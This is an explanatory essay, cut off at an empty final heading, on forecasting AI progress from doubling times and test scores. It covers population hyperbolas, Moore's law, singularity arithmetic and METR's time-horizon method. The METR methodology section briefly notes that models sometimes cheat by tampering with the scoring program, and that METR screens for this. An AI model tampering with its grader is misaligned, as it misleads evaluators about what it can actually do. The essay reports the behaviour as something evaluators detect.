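# Extrapolating AI progress from doubling times and intelligence scores

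## What a doubling time and a test score each measure

Extrapolation is one of the main methods of forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI). A forecaster picks something measurable about AI systems, such as the computing power used to train them, the length of task they can finish or their exam marks, plots it against time, and extends the curve past the last data point. The public mostly sees the results as either a doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double if its growth is exponential, or a score, sometimes an IQ. The two support different arithmetic, and a reader needs to know what quantity each is based on to interpret it as a measure of AI capability.

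Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, gave a widely reported example in Chicago on 19 November 2024. His *Ignite Keynote* (2024) starts from Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Nadella described it as a doubling "in performance" every 18 months and said that with AI, "we've now started to see that doubling every six months or so". The headline of Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Ignite* replaced "performance" with "capabilities", a bigger claim.

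Nadella has described what doubles in different ways. In his *AI Tour Keynote* (2024), in Berlin the month before, he called it "performance". IT-Online reported in the same month that he meant technology overall, including computing power and the use of data and algorithms. In another *AI Tour Keynote* (2025), in Bangalore in January 2025, he called it "capacity". He said the change began in 2010 with deep neural networks and picked up again with graphics chips and perhaps with transformers, the design behind today's language models. He doesn't name a test that an AI took in any of these passages.

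Nadella's figures best fit the computing power that developers use to train AI models. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the average amount has doubled approximately every six months since the early 2010s. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), which covers 121 milestone systems, puts the doubling time at 17 to 29 months before deep learning and 4 to 9 months after, with the change around 2010. These findings match Nadella's 18 months, his six months and his starting date. He cited neither work, so it is an inference that he meant training compute, though a fairly safe one. If it is right, his doubling describes what companies put into AI, and doubling that does not necessarily make the models twice as able.

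### Speed, task length and score

People often confuse how fast an AI works, how long a task it can complete, and how high it scores on a test.

Speed, the simplest measure, is how long the machine takes to do a piece of work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures task length and publishes the results as "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they get right, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. So an AI with a two-hour horizon might need only twenty minutes for a two-hour task. If its successor does the same tasks in ten minutes, speed has doubled without any change in the horizon. The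 horizon doubles if the successor can complete four-hour tasks, even if it works at the old pace.

In a January 2026 note, one of the main developers of the time-horizon method complained that readers mistake the horizon for the time an AI can work alone (METR, 2026). He added that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if an AI needs half as many human interventions, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, and each will take more labour to fix.

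A test score differs from both, since a hard question need not take long to answer. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, raised this with METR's David Rein in the interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation takes about as long, but far fewer people know how to do it. Rein agreed that the horizon leaves this difference out, and said that METR wants it left out. Exams already track expertise, and by the autumn of 2025, when the two spoke, models could solve olympiad mathematics while still struggling with errands not much harder than booking a flight. An AI can therefore improve quickly on one of these measures and slowly on another.

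### The formula and the three curves

If a quantity grows from y1 to y2 over a time t, its doubling time is

T = t · ln 2 / ln(y2/y1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio ln(y2/y1)/ln 2 counts the doublings, and the formula divides the elapsed time by that count. Take an invented program that can finish ten-minute tasks at the start and forty-minute tasks two years later. Then T = 24 × 0.693/1.386 = 12 months.

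The formula gives a doubling time for any two points, even if they aren't comparable. The interim safety report also puts training compute at about 10^15 floating-point operations (the elementary calculations of a computer) for notable models in 2010, and 10^25 for the model Inflection-2 in 2023. Applied to that ten-billion-fold rise over 13 years, the formula gives a doubling time of 4.7 months, well below the six months in the same report. The two differ because the 2010 figure is an average, while the 2023 figure is for the largest model with published training compute.

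The formula also can't be used to tell whether the growth was exponential. In exponential growth the doubling time stays constant. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential early and then levels off. In superexponential growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) gives the doubling time at any moment as ln 2 divided by the relative growth rate, so it shrinks when that rate rises. If the invented program managed tasks of 10, 20 and about 40 minutes in three successive years, a curve of each type could pass through or very near those points.

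| Year | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 200 | Exponential | Superexponential, each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 38 | 40 | 43 |
| 5 | 138 | 320 | 956 |
| 8 | 191 | 2,560 | about 397,000 |

In year 2 the curves are five minutes apart. By year 8 the sigmoid reaches three hours, the exponential a full working week, and the superexponential more than three working years. The superexponential curve goes to infinity in year 10, because its doubling times of 1, 0.9, 0.81 years and so on add up to ten years.

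Real measurements are too imprecise to settle a difference of five minutes in forty, since METR's error bars have historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction. The ceiling of a sigmoid is especially hard to estimate from its early part. Readings of 10, 20 and 36 minutes give a ceiling of 100 minutes. Changing the last reading to 38 raises the ceiling to 200, and changing it to 39 raises it to 400. At 40, there is no ceiling. METR gives this sensitivity as one reason for not fitting a sigmoid to its own data; the other is that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. This is a fair case for preferring an exponential as a description of the past, but it doesn't establish whether future growth will be slower or faster than exponential. The choice of curve can greatly change a forecast. According to METR's January note, varying only the assumed strength of superexponential growth in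 the AI Futures group's model can move the predicted arrival of the first "Automated Coder" between 2028 and 2050.

### When "twice as much" makes sense

A doubling time only makes sense for a quantity that can meaningfully double, such as a length of time, a weight or a count of calculations. These quantities have a true zero, so "twice as much" holds in any unit. Statisticians call their scales ratio scales.

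Celsius is an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Even establishing equal steps was difficult. Filan recounts, from a history of the thermometer, that early proposals for a fixed point included the hottest day of summer, and that water turned out to boil at different temperatures depending on how vigorously it bubbled. The temperature of the steam above it was far more constant. Ability testers have not found a comparably stable reference point.

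Exam marks are safest treated as an ordinal scale, one that supports only ranking. Suppose three pupils score 40, 60 and 80 out of 100, so the best seems twice as good as the weakest. If the examiner adds a hundred easy questions that all three can answer, the marks become 140, 160 and 180. The ratio between best and weakest falls from 2 to 1.3, although the pupils' knowledge hasn't changed. If the examiner instead removes the original exam's twenty hardest questions, which only the best pupil could answer, the marks become 40, 60 and 60. The equal gaps between the original marks came from the examiner's choice of questions.

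An IQ is a rank in a human population. The designers of a test give it to a large sample of people, put the results in order, and place each rank on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than 84% of people is one standard deviation above the mean and gets 115, and someone who does better than 97.7% is two above and gets 130. The even spacing of the scores comes from the bell curve, which the designers chose. An IQ of 140 is a place in the top 0.4% of people and an IQ of 70 is a place in the bottom 2.3%, so the first is not twice the second. On the bell curve, an IQ of 200 corresponds to about one person in 76 billion, several times the number of people alive, so a straight line through rising scores soon reaches numbers that match no human rank.

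### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory (IRT) is the usual way of getting more than a ranking out of right and wrong answers. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form,

P(success) = σ(a(ability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This σ is the link function, the curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap. With a = 1, a test-taker of ability 2 who meets a question of difficulty 1 succeeds with probability σ(1), or 73%. When ability equals difficulty the chance is 50%.

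The main advantage of this method is that it can place test-takers on one scale even if they answered different sets of questions, as long as enough questions overlap to link them. It can therefore compare an early, weak model with a recent, strong one. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses this method to build its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

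The zero on the ability scale is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so an ability of 4 is not twice an ability of 2. Differences in ability are meaningful: with a = 1, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. This holds only if the link function is right, and another curve could stretch one end of the scale without changing the ranking. METR fits a similar S-shaped curve to each AI's successes and failures, using the time that human experts need in place of difficulty. Its results are in minutes and hours, so one result can be twice another. But measuring in units of time does not establish whether an AI with twice the horizon has twice the ability.

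A test can have a sound scale and still measure the wrong ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. Part of the evidence for it in human tests is that people who do well on the puzzles tend to do well at other things too. That connection need not hold for a machine with a very different mix of strengths. By 2018 language models were beating humans on a reading comprehension benchmark but, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* recalls, they were still useless for most tasks. The scores were real, but the benchmark measured something narrower than reading.

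### The steps of an extrapolation

To forecast AI from past data, a forecaster has to choose a measure, put it on a scale, fit a curve, assume that the causes of past growth will continue, and translate the extrapolated number into real ability. If Nadella's claim is about training compute, it handles the first three steps well, because calculations can be counted, their number has a true zero, and an exponential has described its growth for more than a decade. These steps are harder for measures of capability, because models become too capable for the tests to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

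The causes are less secure. Nadella told his Chicago audience that scaling laws "are not physical laws" and that some scepticism was healthy, and in Bangalore he conceded that they become harder to follow as models and data grow. Rein worries that if exponential spending on compute drives the trend in AI abilities, the trend may slow when the economy can no longer fund ever-larger data centres. He had once doubted that a stable trend over calendar time would appear, because so much depends on the decisions of a few companies. When one did appear, he concluded that AI progress is more regular than he had thought.

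The six-month claim is least useful for translation, since a count of calculations doesn't measure what a model can do with them. Even direct measures of ability don't fully show what a model can do in practice. When the best systems could do roughly hour-long tasks half the time, Epoch AI asked why people were still writing their own emails, most of which take less than an hour. Part of the answer is that the measured tasks were mostly software work. On computer tasks that depend on reading a screen, METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

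## Earlier extrapolations: world population, computer speed and the singularity

Forecasters extended growth curves long before there were AI systems to measure, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check. A 1960 paper extrapolated world population growth to reach infinity in November 2026. The computer industry planned around the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which many people mistook for a doubling of speed. From the 1980s onwards, several writers argued that intelligent machines would speed up their own improvement until they reached a "singularity", a point beyond which ordinary forecasting fails.

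### The population curve that reached infinity

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (1960) in the journal Science. They started from the basic equation of population growth,

dN/dt = aN

where N is the number of people and a is the growth rate, births minus deaths per head. If a stays constant, growth is exponential. Biologists often let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and this gives a sigmoid. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping itself alive. They let a rise with N, in proportion to N^(1/k), which leads to

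N = K/(t0 − t)^k

This is a hyperbola, and it reaches infinity at the date t0. Fitting it to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, they found K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t0 = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. The exact day, 13 November, was a joke; Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that it was von Foerster's birthday.

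The infinity is easier to see upside down. When k is 1, the quantity 1/N falls by the same amount every year, and a falling straight line must reach zero. Each doubling of the population also takes half the time remaining. With a century to go, the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after it 25, and so on. (The paper prints 0.445 of the remaining time for a doubling, but its own formula gives 0.50.)

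The table below compares the formula's output with published population figures. The figures for 1927 and 1987 come from Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023), and the 1990 figure is a United Nations number from Cohen's *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* (1992). The later figures come from Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997), DataReportal's *Digital 2026* and StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026).

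| Date | People, by the formula | People, by published estimates | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion | 1.0% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion | 2.5% |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 1997 | 6.3 billion | 5.8 billion | 3.4% |
| November 2022 | 45 billion | 8 billion | 25% |
| July 2026 | about 480 billion | 8.3 billion | 268% |

For thirty years the forecast looked good. According to the historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), it beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists among his articles a 1987 follow-up in Science titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), population fell behind the curve around 1993, while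 Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* has it still ahead in 1994. That difference is small given how uncertain world population counts are.

The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.3% in 1963, according to Our World in Data, and has since dropped to 0.9%. In 1963 the formula required only 1.6%, so the population rose above the curve, which took three decades to catch up. During that time, population figures alone would have seemed to confirm the forecast, even though the growth rate was no longer rising.

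On 13 November 2026, UN figures reported by StatisticsTimes put the world population at about 8.33 billion, growing by 0.83% a year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower count of 8.2 billion in July.

### Why the good fit was weak evidence

Other end dates fit the data nearly as well. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, matches the data reasonably well with a doomsday around 2100 if k is raised to 1.17. According to Yakovenko, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted data up to 2000 with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 by using exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. The original paper's margin of 5.5 years assumes the formula is correct and reflects only the scatter of the points around it.

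Von Foerster and his colleagues defended the extrapolation by noting that it went only 4% beyond their last data point, measured in years since the time of Christ. But it went much further in terms of doublings. On their curve, the population doubled fewer than five times between year 0 and 1958, and then had to double infinitely many times in the next 69 years.

They also argued that Elizabeth I could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 110 years. Modern data make that doubtful. Yakovenko finds that the population before 1700 followed a much slower curve, with its own singularity in the year 3130. The steep hyperbola begins only around 1700, and he attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Similarly, Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, find that the hyperbola holds for about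 290 years. They put the population near 200 million for more than five centuries in antiquity, while von Foerster's formula gives 95 million for year 0. Population growth over the past two millennia probably followed several successive patterns rather than a single law.

The two studies disagree on when hyperbolic growth ended. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues look at the growth rate and put the end about six decades ago, whereas Yakovenko looks at 1/N and puts it after 2000. The earlier date seems more convincing because Yakovenko's own hyperbola gives 8.5 billion people for 2000, when the actual population was about 6 billion.

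The equation's main flaw was that it linked population growth to cooperation and technology and left out how many children people choose to have. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK. The 1960 paper holds up better as a warning than as a prediction, since it called for roughly this change, an average family of just over two children, and its subtitle made the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia.

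*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) shows that a hyperbola fitted to estimates of world GDP for the years 1 to 1973 gives an even earlier doomsday, with output becoming infinite on 23 July 2005. Replacing the failed population curve with one that peaks isn't safe either. Yakovenko's replacement peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030, and the UN's count is already above that, although he fitted his curve to slightly lower World Bank figures. The UN expects a peak of around 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

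### Moore's law and the end of rising clock speeds

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, made his first forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He tracked the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. That number had roughly doubled every year since 1959, and he expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, from about 60 to 65,000 in 1975. The densest chips of 1975 had close to that many components.

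In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, revised the rate in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*. He attributed the past growth to bigger chips, smaller components, and layouts that wasted less space. Designers had little wasted space left to remove, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by about 1980. The 18-month doubling "in performance" that Nadella cited comes from another Intel executive, David House, who combined the growing number of transistors with their rising speed.

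For three decades the distinction hardly mattered, because both were rising. Three well-known processors show what happened next.

| Processor | Year | Transistors | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | 0.00074 GHz |
| Intel Pentium 4 (fastest model) | 2004 | 125 million | 3.8 GHz |
| Apple M1 | 2020 | 16 billion | 3.2 GHz |

The clock speed is the number of basic steps a processor takes per second. On these figures, it doubled every 32 months between 1971 and 2004, and the transistor count doubled every 25 months. From 2004 to 2020 the transistor count continued to double every 27 months, on a chip of about the same area, but the clock speed fell slightly. If the clock speed had kept to its earlier trend, the 2020 chip would have run at about 240 GHz.

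Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat. A circuit's power use is roughly C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effect of shrinking every dimension of a transistor by a factor s. Capacitance and voltage fall by a factor of s and the clock speed can rise by the same factor, so each transistor uses 1/s² as much power. It also takes up 1/s² as much area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. By about 2005 engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors that run on very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With V fixed, the same shrink and rise in clock speed multiply the heat per square millimetre by s². Chip makers therefore stopped raising the clock speed and used the extra transistors to put several processor cores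 side by side.

Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide. In the sixth edition of *Computer Architecture* (2017), John Hennessy and David Patterson report that the performance of single processors on standard tests rose by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, by 23% a year until 2011, by 12% until 2015 and by about 3.5% after that. Performance doubles in 20 months at the first rate and in 20 years at the last. A forecast made in 2000 that computing power would keep doubling could therefore be right about transistor counts but badly wrong about the speed of an ordinary program.

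### Doublings that add up to a finite date

The singularity argument adds a feedback loop to Moore's law. Once machines do the research, faster machines produce the next generation sooner. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, put this into equations in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985) and called the date when they reach infinity the "infinity point". He cautioned that such infinities usually mean the equations stop being valid before that date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, gave a simpler version in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), an essay he has since marked as obsolete. In it, computing speed doubles every two years of research. If AIs of human ability do that research, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on.

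Let the first doubling take a time T, and let each later one take r times as long as the one before, with r between 0 and 1. After n doublings the elapsed time is

S = T + rT + r²T + … + r^(n−1)·T

Multiplying by r and subtracting removes every term except the first and the last, so S − rS = T − r^n·T, and

S = T(1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

As n grows, r^n approaches zero and S approaches T/(1 − r). With Yudkowsky's numbers, T = 2 years and r = ½, the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. Von Foerster's hyperbola also has r = ½, since each doubling takes half as long as the last. The end dates of some superexponential fits to AI data come from the same kind of sum.

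Growth becomes infinite at a finite date only if the doubling times shrink fast enough. If they run T, T/2, T/3, T/4 and so on, each doubling is quicker than the last, and a hundred doublings take about 5.2T. But the total time increases without limit as more doublings are added, so growth never becomes infinite.

It also requires every part of the work to speed up. Suppose one step, such as making a chip or running a physical experiment, takes at least three months however fast the researchers think. Yudkowsky's doublings then take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3. Growth becomes an ordinary exponential and no longer reaches infinity in a finite time. There is still a sixteenfold improvement each year, so this objection rules out a mathematical singularity but doesn't show that progress would be slow.

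The argument also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research. If each takes d times as much as the last, while the researchers work twice as fast, then r = d/2, and the sum is finite only if d is below 2. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Over about twenty doublings, that is about 15% more work for each than for the last, so d is about 1.15 and r about 0.58. This lengthens Yudkowsky's four years to a little under five. The history of chips therefore gives less support than one might expect to the objection that research gets harder. The fixed delays look like a bigger problem for the argument, as do physical limits, since computing power cannot double for ever.

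In *1960*, Alexander (2019) attributes von Foerster's population curve to a loop in which more people produce more technology and technology supports more people. On his account, the fall in population growth broke the loop, which might explain why the curve never reached infinity. AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers. This causal hypothesis cannot be tested with the old population data.

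### Kurzweil's graded predictions

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later joined Google, did much to popularise forecasts with specific dates based on computing trends. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and claimed a success rate of 86% by counting the first two groups.

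Outside graders were much harsher. For *Assessing Kurzweil: The Results* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade the predictions for 2009, and they rated fewer than half true or weakly true. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, and volunteers judged more than half of them false. Some of the disagreement comes from wording, because many of the predictions are that a technology will be common, and graders have to decide how many users count as common.

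Kurzweil's hardware predictions are easier to judge. He expected a $1,000 computer to perform a trillion calculations a second in 2009, and graphics cards costing a few hundred dollars had a higher peak speed by then. For 2019 he expected 20 million billion calculations a second for $4,000 in 1999 money. That sum would have bought several of the best consumer graphics cards of 2019, which together reached a few per cent of the predicted speed, even with low-precision arithmetic. His best-known predictions, human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045, are still open.

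### How well simple extrapolation does in general

Famous failures are a biased sample, so it helps to look at studies that test many technologies at once. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six forecasting formulas on the past costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, was the most accurate, closely followed by a generalised form of Moore's law, by which cost falls exponentially over time. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert and model-based forecasts for energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. The model-based forecasts were generally closer, and both kinds mostly predicted less progress than occurred.

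Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, asked how far such a forecast can be trusted. For 53 technologies they went back to each past year, estimated the average yearly change from a short run of earlier data, extended it by up to 20 years and compared the result with what happened. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift. In the simplest version of that model, the variance of the forecast error is

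σ²(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of the random yearly changes, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of years of data. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from having misjudged the trend. If σ is 15% and the forecaster has five years of data, a typical error is a factor of 1.6 after five years and 4.5 after twenty. The errors that Farmer and Lafond observed grew with the forecasting distance much as their model predicted, after an adjustment for shocks that carry over from one year to the next.

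This is good evidence for extending a trend over a short distance with wide error bars, though Farmer and Lafond introduced a selection effect by leaving out technologies that showed no clear improvement. The formula also covers only random variation around a trend that continues. A forecast of 2020 clock speeds made in 2004, using 33 years of data and the same σ of 15%, would have had a typical error of about a factor of two according to the formula, but the actual error was a factor of 75.

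## METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

METR applies the same kind of trend extrapolation to AI capabilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper's chart soon became a standard starting point for forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. Witkin quotes and rejects that judgment in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

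### How METR makes the chart

METR starts with a collection of tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, and takes a person about three seconds. One eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster. Each task has to be a single piece of work that can't be split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

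METR then pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, which is twice the first time and half the second. When METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

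Each AI model works through a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, read the output and try again. The model attempts every task six times, within limits on time and on how much text it can process. Automatic filters and human reviewers look for attempts in which the model cheated, for example by tampering with the scoring program.

Human time turns out to be a good predictor of which tasks a model can do. According to METR's 2025 summary of the paper, the best models of the day succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people under four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks of more than about four hours. The curve that METR fits to each model's results uses the same link function σ as item response theory:

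P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. Because the formula uses logarithms, it assumes that difficulty increases as much from one hour to two as from ten hours to twenty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that this assumption fails for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI.

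The same curve gives the 80% horizon. σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon lies 1.39/β doublings below the 50% horizon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. These are 3.4 doublings apart, so β is about 0.41, and each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by a third.

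The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar when the main problem with generative AI is its unreliability. A higher bar does give a much shorter horizon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, at four hours, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%. With those figures, the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length, which would put the 99% horizon at under ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects the same at higher levels. Individual models can depart from this pattern. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that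 of older models. METR's reply is a reasonable defence of the doubling time, but it doesn't make a 50% horizon a good guide to what an employer can safely hand over.

The even chance of success at a model's horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks 90 minutes to 3 hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

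Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms:

log₂ h = a + b × (release date)

The slope b is the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time is 1/b. A slope of 0.0051 gives 196 days, and a slope of 0.0112 gives 89 days. METR gets error bars by repeating the calculation many times on random resamples of its tasks and runs.

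### From four minutes to sixteen hours

The table gives METR's estimates for several leading models since GPT-4. Most of the figures come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The Opus 4.5 figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | Developer | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
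| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew at least 240-fold in about three years, which is nearly eight doublings. At the seven-month rate it would have doubled only about five times.

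In January 2026 METR switched to the TH1.1 suite and published new doubling times: 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. A later starting date gives a shorter doubling time because horizons had grown faster among recent models.

The new tasks also changed the estimates. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, increasing the total from 170 to 228. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the original suite and about a fifth shorter on the new one, TH1.1, without any change in the models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes, and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. Comparing GPT-5's old value with Opus 4.5's new one gives an increase of 134%, but the increase is 50% when both models are measured on TH1.1.

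In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12. A penalty that made the curves too flat would explain this pattern. When a model passes most of the tasks, its curve crosses 50% near the longest of them, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The slope matters much less for a model that passes about half of the tasks, because its curve crosses 50% in the middle of the range.

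The jump from 5 hours to 12 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came mostly from the new model, since METR used the same tasks and correction for both. It was also the least certain step in the series up to then.

### Too few long tasks

To measure a model's horizon well, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of the second kind. Lee points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on the model's ability. The 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein stressed at the time that the measurement was "extremely noisy."

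TH1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR measured human times for only five of them. Cotra acknowledges that METR more often has to guess how long such tasks take people. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The interval for that model was 8.5 to 55 hours.

How much this affects the doubling time depends on how far back the comparison goes. METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026, three years after GPT-4's release and seven months after GPT-5's. Applying the formula to each pair of models, with the low, central and high values for Mythos Preview, gives the following doubling times.

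| Compared with | Mythos Preview at 8.5 hours | At 16 hours | At 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (4 minutes) | 5.1 months | 4.6 months | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 (3 hours) | 4.7 months | 2.9 months | 1.7 months |

Even with a sixfold uncertainty in the last model's time horizon, the doubling time over three years is between roughly four and five months, but over seven months the same uncertainty is consistent with anything from steady growth to a dramatic acceleration. There is therefore good evidence that horizons have grown faster since 2023 than before, but METR's data can't establish whether growth sped up again in early 2026.

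Marcus argues that claims of a "broken" chart are exaggerated, because horizons at an 80% success rate are still well below the suite's limit. He has a point, since a four-hour horizon lies well inside the range of the tasks and METR can measure it with more confidence than a 16-hour one. But the 80% horizon depends more on failures on short tasks, so a few faulty short tasks can distort it more, and it too will eventually exceed what the suite can measure.

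METR was already relying on other tests by September 2026, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It used five difficult tasks over ten business days (METR, 2026). In one, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget, and in another it had to rate conceptual arguments. Tests like these can reveal a lot about a particular ability, but five tasks are too few to fit the usual curve.

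### The November 2026 update

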